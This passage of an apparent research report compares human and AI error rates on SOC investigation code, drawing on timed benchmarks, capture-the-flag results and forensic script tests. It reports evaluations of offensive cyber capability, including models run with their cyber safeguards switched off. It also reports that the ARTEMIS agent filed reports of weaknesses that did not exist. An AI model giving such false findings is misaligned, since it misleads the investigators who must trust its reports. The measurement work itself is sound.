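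Even these low rates add up over a whole script. If each line of a ten-line script has a 1.9% chance of a mistake, and mistakes are independent, the script has about a 17% chance of containing at least one. At 3.7% per line, the chance is about 31%. Panko found the same effect in *Hitting the Wall*, where 72 students built a deliberately simple spreadsheet. They got only 1.7% of cells wrong, but 38% of the spreadsheets contained an error.

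People are worse at finding mistakes than at avoiding them. According to Panko, a lone inspector finds 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of software. For spreadsheets the average is about 60%, but the rate depends on the error. In one study of experienced developers, fewer than a tenth found certain errors, and nobody found them all. Beginners make roughly twice as many mistakes as people with more than six months' experience, but further experience barely lowers the rate. In another experiment, spreadsheet experience made inspectors faster but no better at finding errors.

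Small mistakes should accumulate in analysts' code too, since the effect is mostly arithmetic, and analysts should also find it hard to check their own work. The exact error rates are much less likely to carry over from spreadsheets. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* warns against applying laboratory error rates uncritically even to spreadsheets in real use, because the conditions differ. Analysts also run their scripts, which exposes crashes, and not every faulty line changes the answer. On the other hand, a correct script can depend on facts such as which time zone a server uses, which spreadsheet formulas usually do not.

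Studies of people learning SQL come closer to the analyst's work, because Microsoft's Log Parser, mentioned in the New York case, uses a version of that language. *SQLRepair* (2021) collected 2,420 queries from 52 students, of which 2,204 were wrong. Of the wrong queries, 693 had syntax errors, which a database rejects, and 1,511 had semantic errors, meaning that they did not do what the exercise asked. Students could try a problem up to 50 times, so these figures count drafts and greatly overstate how often final answers were wrong. They do suggest that error messages catch only a minority of mistakes. *Learning SQL from within* (2024) cites evidence that logical errors, which only someone who knows the task can recognise, are among the most likely to survive repeated correction.

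Analysts often adapt old queries, and Allen and Parsons tested this practice. They asked 157 students from six US universities to answer questions from a database, sometimes with sample queries that answered a similar question. One task was to count how often professors had employed students from Arizona. The sample queries for it found the highest wage earned by a student from Alaska. Adapting them meant changing the state, replacing the maximum with a count and removing an unneeded table.

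Students were right 44.3% of the time without sample queries and 21.5% with them. The samples reduced the time taken by about 40%, and confidence was almost identical, at 3.55 out of 5 without samples and 3.53 with them. Students were much better at superficial changes, such as replacing the name of the state, than at changes to the query's structure. In the journal version, *Is Query Reuse Potentially Harmful?* (2010), Allen and Parsons attribute the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point.

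This is probably the closest of these experiments to an analyst editing a draft from a model, but the comparison is still loose. The samples were deliberately written to answer a different question, whereas a model's draft is meant to answer the question asked. The students were also beginners, and the researchers had told them that a competent employee wrote the samples. The finding about confidence seems the most worrying for a SOC, where an analyst may get a request as vague as "find out how they got in." Casterella and Vijayasarathy likewise found that overconfidence grew as queries became more complex and requests vaguer.

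### What time pressure changes

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers on the subject. Of those that tested outcomes statistically, nine found that time pressure lowered quality and three found the opposite, all on weak evidence. Most also found that people worked more efficiently, at least under moderate pressure. The reviewers suspect that quality falls simply because people spend less time on the work.

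One of the reviewed experiments timed people who tested software by hand. Hurried testers found fewer defects each but more per hour, so several hurried testers together would have found 71% more defects for the same total effort. A SOC could try giving two hurried analysts the same question, but conflicting answers can't be added together the way testers' defect lists can.

Query writing seems to be an exception to the gain in efficiency under time pressure. *The Effects of Task Complexity and Time Availability Limitations on Human Performance* (Topi and colleagues, 2005) reports that people given less time did not work faster and produced fewer correct queries. The drop was clear on simple tasks (p < 0.001) but less certain on complex ones (p = 0.13). After the researchers adjusted for time spent, the time limit made no difference, but task complexity mattered at every limit. Kuutila and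 colleagues quote their explanation that people "did not have good mechanisms for accelerating their work". Experienced analysts have some, such as saved queries, but Allen and Parsons's results show that these can have drawbacks.

Time pressure may also change the kind of mistake developers make. A telecom company in the review attributed 40% of all its defects to time pressure, but 70% of those involving inefficient or wrong logic. Such defects could well be silent errors. However, these figures rely on people's own explanations, and developers who missed a deadline may be quick to blame it.

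Panko reproduces multipliers, published in 1983, for error rates under moderately high stress. Skilled workers make twice as many mistakes as usual on step-by-step tasks, and five times as many on tasks that involve diagnosis and decisions. Novices make four and ten times as many, respectively. Investigations are diagnostic work, so stress plausibly raises analysts' error rates too, but multiplying a spreadsheet error rate by five would not give a credible estimate for an L2 analyst. A credible estimate would require testing analysts on investigation code under realistic limits.

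### Thirty analysts and thirty model runs

In a hypothetical study, 30 L2 analysts each have 30 minutes to write a script for the same case, and a model attempts the same task 30 times.

| | Analysts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 15 | 24 |
| Silent error | 6 | 5 |
| Timeout | 9 | 0 |
| Crash | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, of all attempts | 50% | 80% |
| Silent errors, of all attempts | 20% | 17% |
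| Silent errors, of submitted answers | 29% (6 of 21) | 17% (5 of 29) |

The model gave far more correct answers than the analysts but made only slightly fewer silent errors per attempt. The silent-error rate across all attempts is useful to a manager who wants to know how often a case will end in a wrong conclusion. The rate among submissions, which exclude the model's crashed run, is useful to an analyst deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received. Timeouts lower the analysts' rate across all attempts, because people who ran out of time submitted no answer that could be wrong. With another half hour, some of the nine would probably have submitted silent errors.

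With samples this small, the percentages are rough. A Wilson interval is a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion. For an observed share p out of n attempts, its 95% limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 67% for 15 correct answers out of 30, and about 63% to 90% for the model's 24. These intervals overlap slightly, but a standard test of the difference still gives a p-value of about 0.015. For silent errors, the intervals are about 10% to 37% and 7% to 34%, so the study doesn't show which side makes more of them.

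All these calculations treat the attempts as independent, which is reasonable for 30 analysts who trained in different places and have different habits. The 30 runs come from one model with one prompt, so they are more like one analyst doing the task 30 times and forgetting each attempt. All five silent errors might come from the same misreading of the time zone. The model's interval describes how consistently it handles this one task. Another model, or a differently worded prompt, could do much better or worse.

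Using 30 analysts does not make up for having only one task. If the case depends on a file format that the model handles well, the study will overstate the model's ability however many people take part. Suppose results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means that the choice of task makes no difference and 1 means that every run of a task ends the same way. With m runs per task, the usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.5. Thirty runs of one task then provide about as much evidence about tasks of this kind as two independent attempts. Three runs of each of ten tasks are equivalent to 15 independent attempts, and one run of each of 30 tasks is equivalent to 30.

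A better study would therefore draw perhaps 20 or 30 tasks from real case records, covering queries, parsers and decoding in their usual proportions. Each analyst could do a few tasks, and the model could do every task several times. The analysis should treat both tasks and analysts as samples.

### Time to a checked answer

Accuracy and writing speed still leave out the work of checking. Let W be the time to write the code, or prompt for it, and run it. Let V be the time to check the output, e the chance that the code is wrong, c the chance that the check catches an error, and R the time to repair it. Every attempt costs W and V, while only errors that somebody catches cost R. The expected time to a checked answer is:

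T = W + V + e × c × R

A share e × (1 − c) of attempts still ends in an error that nobody caught. With invented figures, in minutes:

| | Analyst's own code | Model's code |
|---|---|---|
| Write and run (W) | 20 | 3 |
| Check (V) | 5 | 12 |
| Chance of error (e) | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of catching it (c) | 60% | 50% |
| Repair (R) | 10 | 20 |
| Time to a checked answer (T) | 26.8 | 17 |
| Errors nobody caught | 12% | 10% |

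The analyst takes longer to check and repair the model's code because they did not write it. The model writes code almost seven times as fast as the analyst, but the checked answer is ready only about 1.6 times as fast.

Model-written code saves time as long as it saves more minutes on writing than it adds to checking and repair. Here, writing takes 17 fewer minutes, while checking and repair take 7.2 more. The advantage disappears if checking the model's code takes about 22 minutes instead of 12. A checked answer would still take 14 minutes if the model wrote the code instantly, so faster writing could save at most three more minutes, while halving the checking time would save six.

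Measured values for V and c are scarce but clearly not negligible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), people finding and fixing errors in model-written SQL succeeded about 53% of the time and took just over two minutes on average. They did better on local errors, such as a wrong sorting direction, than on errors involving several tables.

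Time pressure probably lowers c as well. Participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming competitions, preferred to review AI code in small pieces, but when short of time they accepted larger pieces and checked them less closely. In a pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. Asking for a written justification may help, and it need not take long. In an experiment on choosing software to buy, included in Kuutila and colleagues' review, people searched for information best when they were short of time but had to justify their choice in writing. A SOC could ask for one line with each result, naming the files the script read and the time zone it assumed.

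The formula makes a team that never catches an error look faster, because that team spends no time on repairs. Adding e × (1 − c) × M corrects this, where M is the time eventually lost to an uncaught error. Raising c, the chance of catching an error, by some amount then justifies up to e × (that amount) × (M − R) minutes of extra checking. If better checking raises c from 50% to 80% for the model's code, it justifies up to 2.4 extra minutes when an hour is lost to each uncaught error, and about 28 when an eight-hour day is lost.

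It also assumes that repairs work. If the analyst instead prompts again after catching an error, and each new draft has the same chance of being wrong, the expected time becomes (W + V) / (1 − e × c). With the figures above, that is 16.7 minutes instead of 17, but about 11% of answers are now uncaught errors, since the new drafts can be silently wrong too. Assuming equal chances favors the model, because a model that has misread the log format may well misread it again.

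### The rework penalty in a SOC's budget

Casoria and colleagues use a similar calculation to estimate when AI pays for itself in a SOC. They express the time a task takes with a model as a share of the time it takes by hand:

E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

E is the chance that the model's answer is correct. The speed ratio η is the time a correct answer takes, including prompting and checking, as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. The rework penalty β is the time wasted on a wrong answer before the analyst redoes the whole task by hand, measured as the same kind of fraction. The reference value for both is 0.75, so a correct answer saves a quarter of the manual time and a wrong one adds three quarters to it.

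With those values, the expression simplifies to 1.75 − E, and the model saves labour only if it is right more than 75% of the time. The most accurate model type in the simulations, at 92%, reduces the work to 83% of the manual time, while one at 58% increases it to 117%. If analysts could recognise a wrong answer immediately, β would be zero and any accuracy above zero would save labour.

This is the formula for a checked answer under two strict assumptions: the analyst catches every error (c = 1) and repairs each one by redoing the whole task by hand. In the invented example, these assumptions raise the model's time from 17 minutes to about 20. They make AI look slower than it would be if small repairs were enough. They also make it look safer, since no wrong answer gets through.

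Casoria and colleagues found most configurations unprofitable after they added the cost of the technology and simulated the uncertainty in their inputs. In the reference case, adoption paid off with high confidence only for accurate models that the SOC accessed over the internet, when uncertainty was low and one-off costs were below about 10% of the existing operating cost. That limit rose to about 20% if errors were recognised immediately, and to 80–90% under full automation, in which correct answers need no analyst time.

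That last figure depends on the assumption about errors, which is hardest to defend under full automation because nobody reviews each answer. Casoria and colleagues recognise this and calculate how many undetected errors the savings could cover. Using an average US breach cost of $10.22 million, they find that even their most accurate model would stop paying for itself if its mistakes caused more than one such breach about every seven years.

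The inputs are rough. The researchers based the minutes per alert on their own experience, with review by senior practitioners, and the simulations leave out containment, when scripts that change live systems are often run. The accuracy figures come mainly from multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, many of them run on models that are now obsolete. A model that picks the right option 92% of the time may write correct log queries more or less often than that. A SOC applying the calculation to investigation code would need to measure E by scoring the model's scripts against ground truth, and to estimate how many wrong results its own analysts let through.

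## Timed experts and competition teams as human baselines

Researchers have recorded hundreds of timed attempts by skilled people on tasks that AI models also try, though very few of those tasks come from investigations. The best-known measure from this work is the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, points out that it also does not measure how long an agent can work unattended.

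### From human times to a horizon

METR introduced the measure, and the security studies below follow its method. Researchers time people on each task and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts. They run the model several times on every task and record how often it succeeds. Then they fit a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for a task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The fitted value h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and it gives 50% when t equals h. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

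Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, the curve for a model with a one-hour horizon looks like this:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

The same model would succeed at a fifteen-minute task about 77% of the time. It would therefore fail nearly a quarter of the quick jobs that fill an L1 analyst's shift, even though they are well under its one-hour horizon. An analyst who wants to act on answers without checking them needs the horizon at a success rate of 95% or higher, which Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure with confidence.

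The researchers trust the growth trend more than any single horizon estimate, because if tasks of a certain length happen to be easy for models, every model's horizon rises together and the growth rate hardly changes. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an enlarged task suite as almost saturated.

### Where METR's human times come from

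For the longer software and research tasks in its original suite, METR collected 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded. On the suite's very short single-step tasks, which take 1 to 30 seconds, 236 of 249 human attempts succeeded. Researchers themselves estimated the human time for 21 of the longer tasks.

The enlarged suite has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of them use an expert's estimate because METR had no valid human timing, often because nobody had succeeded. The other tasks typically had about four attempts each. If half of those attempts fail, the official human time is an average of only two results, and it is probably too short because it excludes everyone who got stuck.

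A time horizon also leaves out human failures. METR's paid contractors completed only about half of the longer tasks they attempted, partly because of how METR paid them, so a model that completes half of the long tasks isn't necessarily less reliable than they were. The time horizon uses human times to measure how difficult tasks are. It doesn't measure whether people or models are more likely to get a task right.

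A model's time horizon depends on whose working times were used to measure it. On issues from METR's own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Kwa and colleagues found that the models did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. By those ratios, a two-hour horizon could correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for a person who knows the system. A SOC whose analysts search the same logs every week should similarly shorten a published horizon before comparing it with its own work.

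### Tasks between two and thirty minutes

METR's curve assumes that multiplying the human time by ten always makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f that can rise at any rate but never fall, and that all the systems share:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

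Each system has its own ability parameter, α. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty and allows related tasks to be hard or easy together. These models predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did.

The fitted curve is close to METR's straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian dispute how to interpret distances on the scale, not the exponential growth in horizons.

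This makes time horizons hard to apply to investigation code, much of which takes between 2 and 30 minutes to write. If log queries behave like METR's software tasks, which nobody has shown, then knowing that an analyst needs 25 minutes for one query and 5 for another is almost no help in predicting which one the model will get wrong. Whether the log's documentation states the time zone may matter much more. The 77% worked out above comes from METR's original curve, which is least reliable at the task lengths a SOC cares about. A team would do better to run the model on twenty of its own past queries than to convert a published horizon into an expected accuracy.

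### CyBashBench: timing the writing of commands

The nearest thing to a timed human baseline for investigation code is CyBashBench, a set of short command-line tasks of the kind security professionals do. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) introduced it to fill a gap in very short tasks. Older models could complete only tasks that take a person seconds, so their task-length horizons could not be measured without such tasks. The first version had 200 tasks with human times of 1 to 30 seconds. Peters combined it with four existing datasets, including NL2Bash, which pairs plain-language requests with the commands that fulfil them.

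Peters included only tasks that a security expert would plausibly meet often. The tasks came in six short formats, some testing recall and others recognition. Because many different commands can do the same job, OpenAI's o4-mini model graded each answer on whether it was functionally equivalent to a correct one.

A SOC analyst writes commands like this all day. In an invented example, not taken from the benchmark, an analyst wants to count the requests each address made to a web server. The usual one-line command takes the address column from the log, sorts it, and counts repeated lines with the standard tool `uniq`. If the analyst forgets to sort first, the command still runs, but `uniq` only merges repeats that are next to each other. An address with 900 requests may appear as hundreds of entries with counts of one or two, and a quick look at the busiest addresses could miss it. The command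 takes twenty seconds to write and the mistake produces no error message, but a test of command-writing can catch it.

Such a test is much less likely to catch a mistake about the data. In a task that takes seconds, the solver has to be told which column holds the visitor's address, or be given a format that everybody knows. In an investigation, the analyst often has to find that out first. IIS logs usually list the server's own address well before the visitor's, and a command that picks the wrong one will still run without an error. CyBashBench is therefore close to investigation code in its language and purpose but covers only the easiest part of it. The ten-line script in the New York case failed because of when the server started a new file, and a twenty-second task is too short to include a problem like that.

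An AI grader that compares two commands by reading them may miss a difference that shows up only on unusual input, such as a file name with a space. Running both commands on planted test data would be safer.

The human times were the weakest part of the 2025 study. Peters completed some of the tasks by hand to get a few reference times and estimated the rest. In a later progress update, Peters acknowledged that the time estimates had relied heavily on AI assistance, that each model had only one try at each task, and that all the longer tasks came from competitions. Peters promised repeated runs, a wider range of tasks, and time estimates from a paid professional.

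Those plans grew into a larger study by Lyptus Research, which Peters describes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* as a not-for-profit AI safety group in Australia. Lyptus worked with ten professional security practitioners and used 291 tasks, 127 of them from CyBashBench. Of the CyBashBench tasks, 36 had real human timings, and the human times for the other 91 are still estimates.

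Real timings for 36 tasks are a clear improvement on one person's guesses, but ten people are too few to divide into skill tiers, so the timings reveal little about how analysts differ. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a recruitment notice, offered professionals tasks matched to their skills. This is a sensible way to measure how long a competent specialist needs, but a SOC analyst has to handle whatever alert comes next, so the matched times are probably shorter than a typical analyst's. Very short tasks are also hard to time accurately, because reading the question for a fifteen-second command can easily take as long as typing the answer.

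Lyptus apparently avoided one common source of unfairness by having people and models work in much the same environment. A small program, described on PyPI's *hte cli* page, seems to have run the human sessions. It gave people their tasks through Inspect, a framework for testing AI models.

### What a larger token budget did to the result

The Lyptus study's main findings concern much longer tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 50% success on tasks that take experts about three hours, with a budget of two million tokens per task. The length of task that models could complete half the time, measured by how long experts take, had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

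The command-writing tasks have almost no influence on that three-hour figure. By METR's curve, with the ratio of five used above, a model with a three-hour horizon should get more than 99% of thirty-second tasks right. All the CyBashBench tasks are at the top of the curve, where they no longer distinguish good models from one another, so the long offensive tasks determine the horizon. The part of the study most like investigation code is therefore the least useful for comparing current models. For a SOC, the share of the 127 commands that each model got wrong, with a list of the errors, would be more useful than the model's horizon.

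Raising the budget for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens increased its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is about 1.76 doublings. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress in models. Lyptus took this as a sign that it was still underestimating how fast the models were improving. The result also means that a horizon is hard to interpret without its token budget.

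Comparing the two studies also shows how much the method matters. In mid-2025 Peters put the best models' horizon at six minutes. Opus 4.6 came out eight months later with a horizon of around three hours. Extending the newer trend back eight months gives the best model of mid-2025 a horizon of about seventy minutes, more than ten times Peters's estimate. Most of that gap probably comes from changes in tasks, human times, budgets and prompting. A SOC manager who planned around the six-minute figure would have been badly misled, even though the two studies agree fairly well on the speed of growth (a doubling every five months or so).

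### The UK AI Security Institute's suite

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more human timings than Lyptus seems to have had, but for a different kind of work. In its narrow cyber suite, each self-contained task requires a model to find and exploit a weakness. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts were timed on over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AISI focuses on 80% success instead of 50%, and it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable across years.

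A complete time-horizon claim states the conditions under which it holds. For example, in AISI's setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the test suite. Few press reports of a time horizon include all these conditions.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that this 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been 8 months. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed the trend and reached the limit of what the task suite can measure. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so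 high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Those six tasks also have the fewest human timings, so baseline data is becoming scarcest in the range where the models are now working. The reason is that expert time is expensive. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment notice for a Stanford study, offers experts $2,000 for about ten hours. At that rate, having five experts attempt each of six eight-hour tasks would cost $48,000, and some of the attempts would fail.

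AISI also groups its tasks by the experience they should require. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 tasks: 18 for technical people with little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in security, 19 for practitioners with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. This looks much like the L1 to L3 scheme, but the labels describe the tasks. A model that solves the practitioner tasks has done what a practitioner should be able to do, which is a weaker result than outscoring a group of real practitioners on the same test.

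For longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. It estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of them, The Last Ones. The token budget also affects performance on these ranges. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

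The most recent range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The five hours in the headline refers to a single run.

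These hours are the model's running time, so they aren't comparable to the 20 human hours for The Last Ones, which is also a different network. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do unaided, but it is incomplete as a comparison with people without human times on the same network.

### First-solve times and the fastest team

In a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), teams solve prepared security puzzles, each of which hides a short string of text called a flag. Submitting the flag proves that the team solved the puzzle. *Cybench* (2024) turned 40 such puzzles from four professional-level competitions into a benchmark for AI models. It measures a puzzle's difficulty by its first-solve time, which Yan defines in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* as the time the first human team took to solve it. Because this measure records only the fastest team, it makes people look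 quicker than they usually are. The times range from 2 minutes to about 25 hours.

First-solve times require no new data collection, since the organisers have already recorded them, and they come from people who were trying hard to win. But they measure only the fastest team out of everyone who entered, so they don't show how long a typical expert would need.

When a puzzle's "human time" is the fastest team's time, it can depend heavily on how many teams enter. Suppose the median team takes four hours, about two thirds of teams take between two and eight hours, and the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The fastest team will typically finish in about 68 minutes if 20 teams enter and about 37 minutes if 200 enter. The "human time" almost halves even though the puzzle and the teams' average skill are the same.

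A first-solve time in a competition can be longer or shorter than the time one expert would need to do the work, and it is impossible to tell which from the figure alone. It can be longer because the clock keeps running when a team leaves a puzzle until the second day to work on one worth more points. It can be shorter because several people may work on the puzzle together. If four people do, one hour on the clock represents four hours of labour.

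How much it matters that these baselines come from unusually fast people depends on the claim. A model that beats a competition's first-solve time was faster than the fastest team, so it very likely beat an ordinary analyst's time on that puzzle too. Even if it loses to the first-solve time, it may still be faster than everyone in a security operations center (SOC). If a model's time horizon is calculated from human times that are too short, the horizon will also be too short.

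The models' own speed also needs careful interpretation. In one *Cybench* setup that guided models through each puzzle in smaller steps, GPT-4o spent 171 minutes on all 40 puzzles, mainly because it gave up or went wrong quickly. Cybench has since become much less useful for telling strong models apart. Peters notes that in November 2025, Anthropic reported a first-attempt success rate of about 82% for Opus 4.5 on a subset of the puzzles.

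### A whole field of competitors

That same month, Hack The Box, a company that runs online security training and competitions, held NeuroGrid, an event with an AI side and a human side. A full field of entrants should be a better baseline than one winning team. The AI side had a 3.2x advantage over the human side across the whole field, but only a 1.69x advantage among the top 5%. The only complete solution came from the human side.

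An open competition attracts many people who try a few puzzles and then stop. Suppose 80 of 100 human teams solve 5 puzzles each and the other 20 solve 20 each, for an average of 8. AI teams that average 24 puzzles would solve three times as many as the average human team, but only 1.2 times as many as the committed human teams. People who enter an AI system are also likely to be keener than the average entrant. So the 3.2 figure partly reflects who signed up and how long they kept competing.

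Looking only at the top 5% removes most of the casual players, but it doesn't represent a normal SOC shift either. A paid L2 analyst works on a case until it is finished or somebody takes over, and probably falls somewhere between the casual and elite entrants. A SOC therefore can't use either ratio to estimate what it would gain.

Separate forensics results would also be useful to investigators. In forensics puzzles, players examine evidence such as a disk image or recorded network traffic, which is much closer to an analyst's work than breaking into a website or attacking a cipher. An AI team could have a large overall lead because of ciphers but no lead in forensics, or the reverse. A single event usually has only a few forensics puzzles, so the forensics result would need wide error bars.

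### Ten professionals on a live network

The penetration test by Lin, Jones and colleagues avoids several of these problems. Ten professionals and the AI agent ARTEMIS searched the same live university network, which nobody had prepared as a puzzle, and the comparison covers everyone who took part, not just the winner.

ARTEMIS found nine valid weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional penetration tester. Other AI agents in the study, running on similar models, did worse than most of the people. The software around a model, which controls how it plans and divides the work, made a large difference, so ARTEMIS's result can't be credited to the model alone.

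The more interesting figure for investigators is ARTEMIS's 82% rate of valid reports. The rest described weaknesses that did not exist, and AI agents made such false reports at a higher rate than people. In a CTF, this kind of mistake has almost no consequence, because the system rejects the wrong flag and the player carries on. The university network had no answer key, so false reports went to the researchers as findings and somebody had to check them.

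ARTEMIS's task was still easier than an investigator's in one respect. A penetration tester can often prove a weakness exists by exploiting it, with permission, but an investigator can't rerun a past intrusion to check whether an explanation of it is right.

### Investigations without a flag

A flag reduces the checking time V to seconds and raises c, the chance of catching an error, to almost 100%. A competitor who can check answers against a flag can guess, fail and try again. So can a model with a large token budget, and part of the jump from 3.1 to 10.5 hours may depend on tasks where the model could tell whether it had succeeded. Extra tokens will probably help less with a log query, because a model that has misread the time zone gets no signal to try again.

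Some investigation code does provide a partial substitute for a flag:

| Code | Sign that it worked | What the sign can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding script | Readable text appears | A part of the file that the script skipped |
| Parser | The values look sensible | Plausible values that are wrong, like the drone's position |
| Detection rule | It flags the known malware | Other versions it misses, and harmless files it flags |
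| Log query | The output looks reasonable | Records in another file or another time zone |

Competition results should carry over best to decoding, where a wrong attempt usually produces obvious nonsense, and worst to log queries, the code L1 and L2 analysts write most often. This ranking is a judgement based on how the tasks work, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Every CTF puzzle also has a flag, so competitors always have a reason to keep looking. In a SOC, the correct conclusion is often that there is nothing to find, because many alerts are false alarms and some logs never recorded the event in question. A system could therefore do very well in competitions and still report an intruder every time there wasn't one.

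Kwa and colleagues scored their software tasks on 16 features that make real work messier than a test, such as a situation that changes while one is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones that took people just as long, although they improved over time at a similar rate on both. The models also struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information, and both conditions are typical of an investigation. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones are far more capable, so the size of the gap today is unclear.

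The offensive results show that current models can write commands, read unfamiliar systems and keep working for hours, all of which an investigator must do. They are weaker evidence about defence as a whole. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that offence-only tests such as CTFs leave out whatever AI does for defenders.

A time horizon for investigation code would not be hard to design. Researchers would time L1, L2 and L3 analysts on past cases with known answers, include some cases in which nothing happened, and accept one final answer per attempt without revealing whether it was right. They would publish the analysts' success rate alongside their times. A model's 80% horizon on such cases would be more useful to a SOC than any of the figures above, even if it were only ten minutes.

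## AI-written forensic scripts and detection rules tested for correctness

Commands like those in CyBashBench take seconds to write. Parsers, search scripts and detection rules take longer and depend more on the data, so the safest way to score them is to run them on data with known contents. Several research teams have done this with AI-written code. Their tests catch silent errors that someone reading the code would miss, but few measure how often people make the same errors.

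### How NIST tests a forensic tool

Forensic results may end up in court, so NIST runs a Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme. For each forensic task, such as recovering deleted files, NIST specifies what a tool must do, turns those requirements into test cases, and supplies data with known contents. A tester runs the tool on the data and compares the output with the expected results.

NIST, for example, supplies Windows and Linux disk images (complete copies of a disk's contents) for testing string search tools, which look for words across a whole disk. The search words appear in ordinary files, in deleted files and in space that no file currently uses. Each line that contains one has its own four-digit number, so the tester can see exactly which lines a tool missed. In the simplest case, a search for "DireWolf" has to return lines 0896, 0898 and 0900, among others. Harder cases require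 whole-word matches, searches in Korean or Cyrillic, or recognising anything that looks like a phone number.

The drone parser's user lacked this kind of ground truth, which works equally well for a commercial product and a ten-line script.

### The first AutoDFBench study

Wickramasekara, Densmore and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDFBench*, automated the procedure so that it could score code written by AI models. Their software sends a request to a model, extracts the script from the reply, runs it on NIST's disk image under a time limit, and compares the output with the expected results. For each test it calculates F1, which combines precision and recall:

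F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example with eight malicious uploads, the script that found six of them and nothing else has an F1 of 0.86. The script that found all eight but also flagged 40 harmless uploads has an F1 of 0.29. The AutoDFBench score is the average F1 over all the test cases.

The team tested five models on 121 string-search cases. For each case, each model wrote scripts in two programming languages from both a short and a detailed prompt, with ten scripts per combination. This produced 4,840 scripts per model and 24,200 in total.

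None of the models performed satisfactorily. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.043 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.036, where a perfect tool scores 1. Only 11 of GPT-4o's 4,840 scripts got a case completely right, and none of Llama 3's did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each solved about 90% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of short Python programs, so general coding scores were a poor guide to forensic ones.

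The prompt affected scores more than the choice between the two leading models did. The detailed prompt had 418 words and suggested libraries, commands and examples, while the short one had 105 words and no such hints. GPT-4o scored about seven times higher with the detailed prompt. Anyone who later gives these tasks to people will have to decide whether to give them the detailed prompt too.

Retries appeared to help even more. When Wickramasekara and colleagues kept only the best of the ten scripts for each case, Claude's score rose from 0.036 to about 0.43. But they needed NIST's answers to pick the best script, and an investigator, who would not have those answers, would end up much closer to 0.036.

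An average F1 also hides what went wrong, since a script that crashes and one that returns only irrelevant lines both score zero.

### Scripts that crash and scripts that mislead

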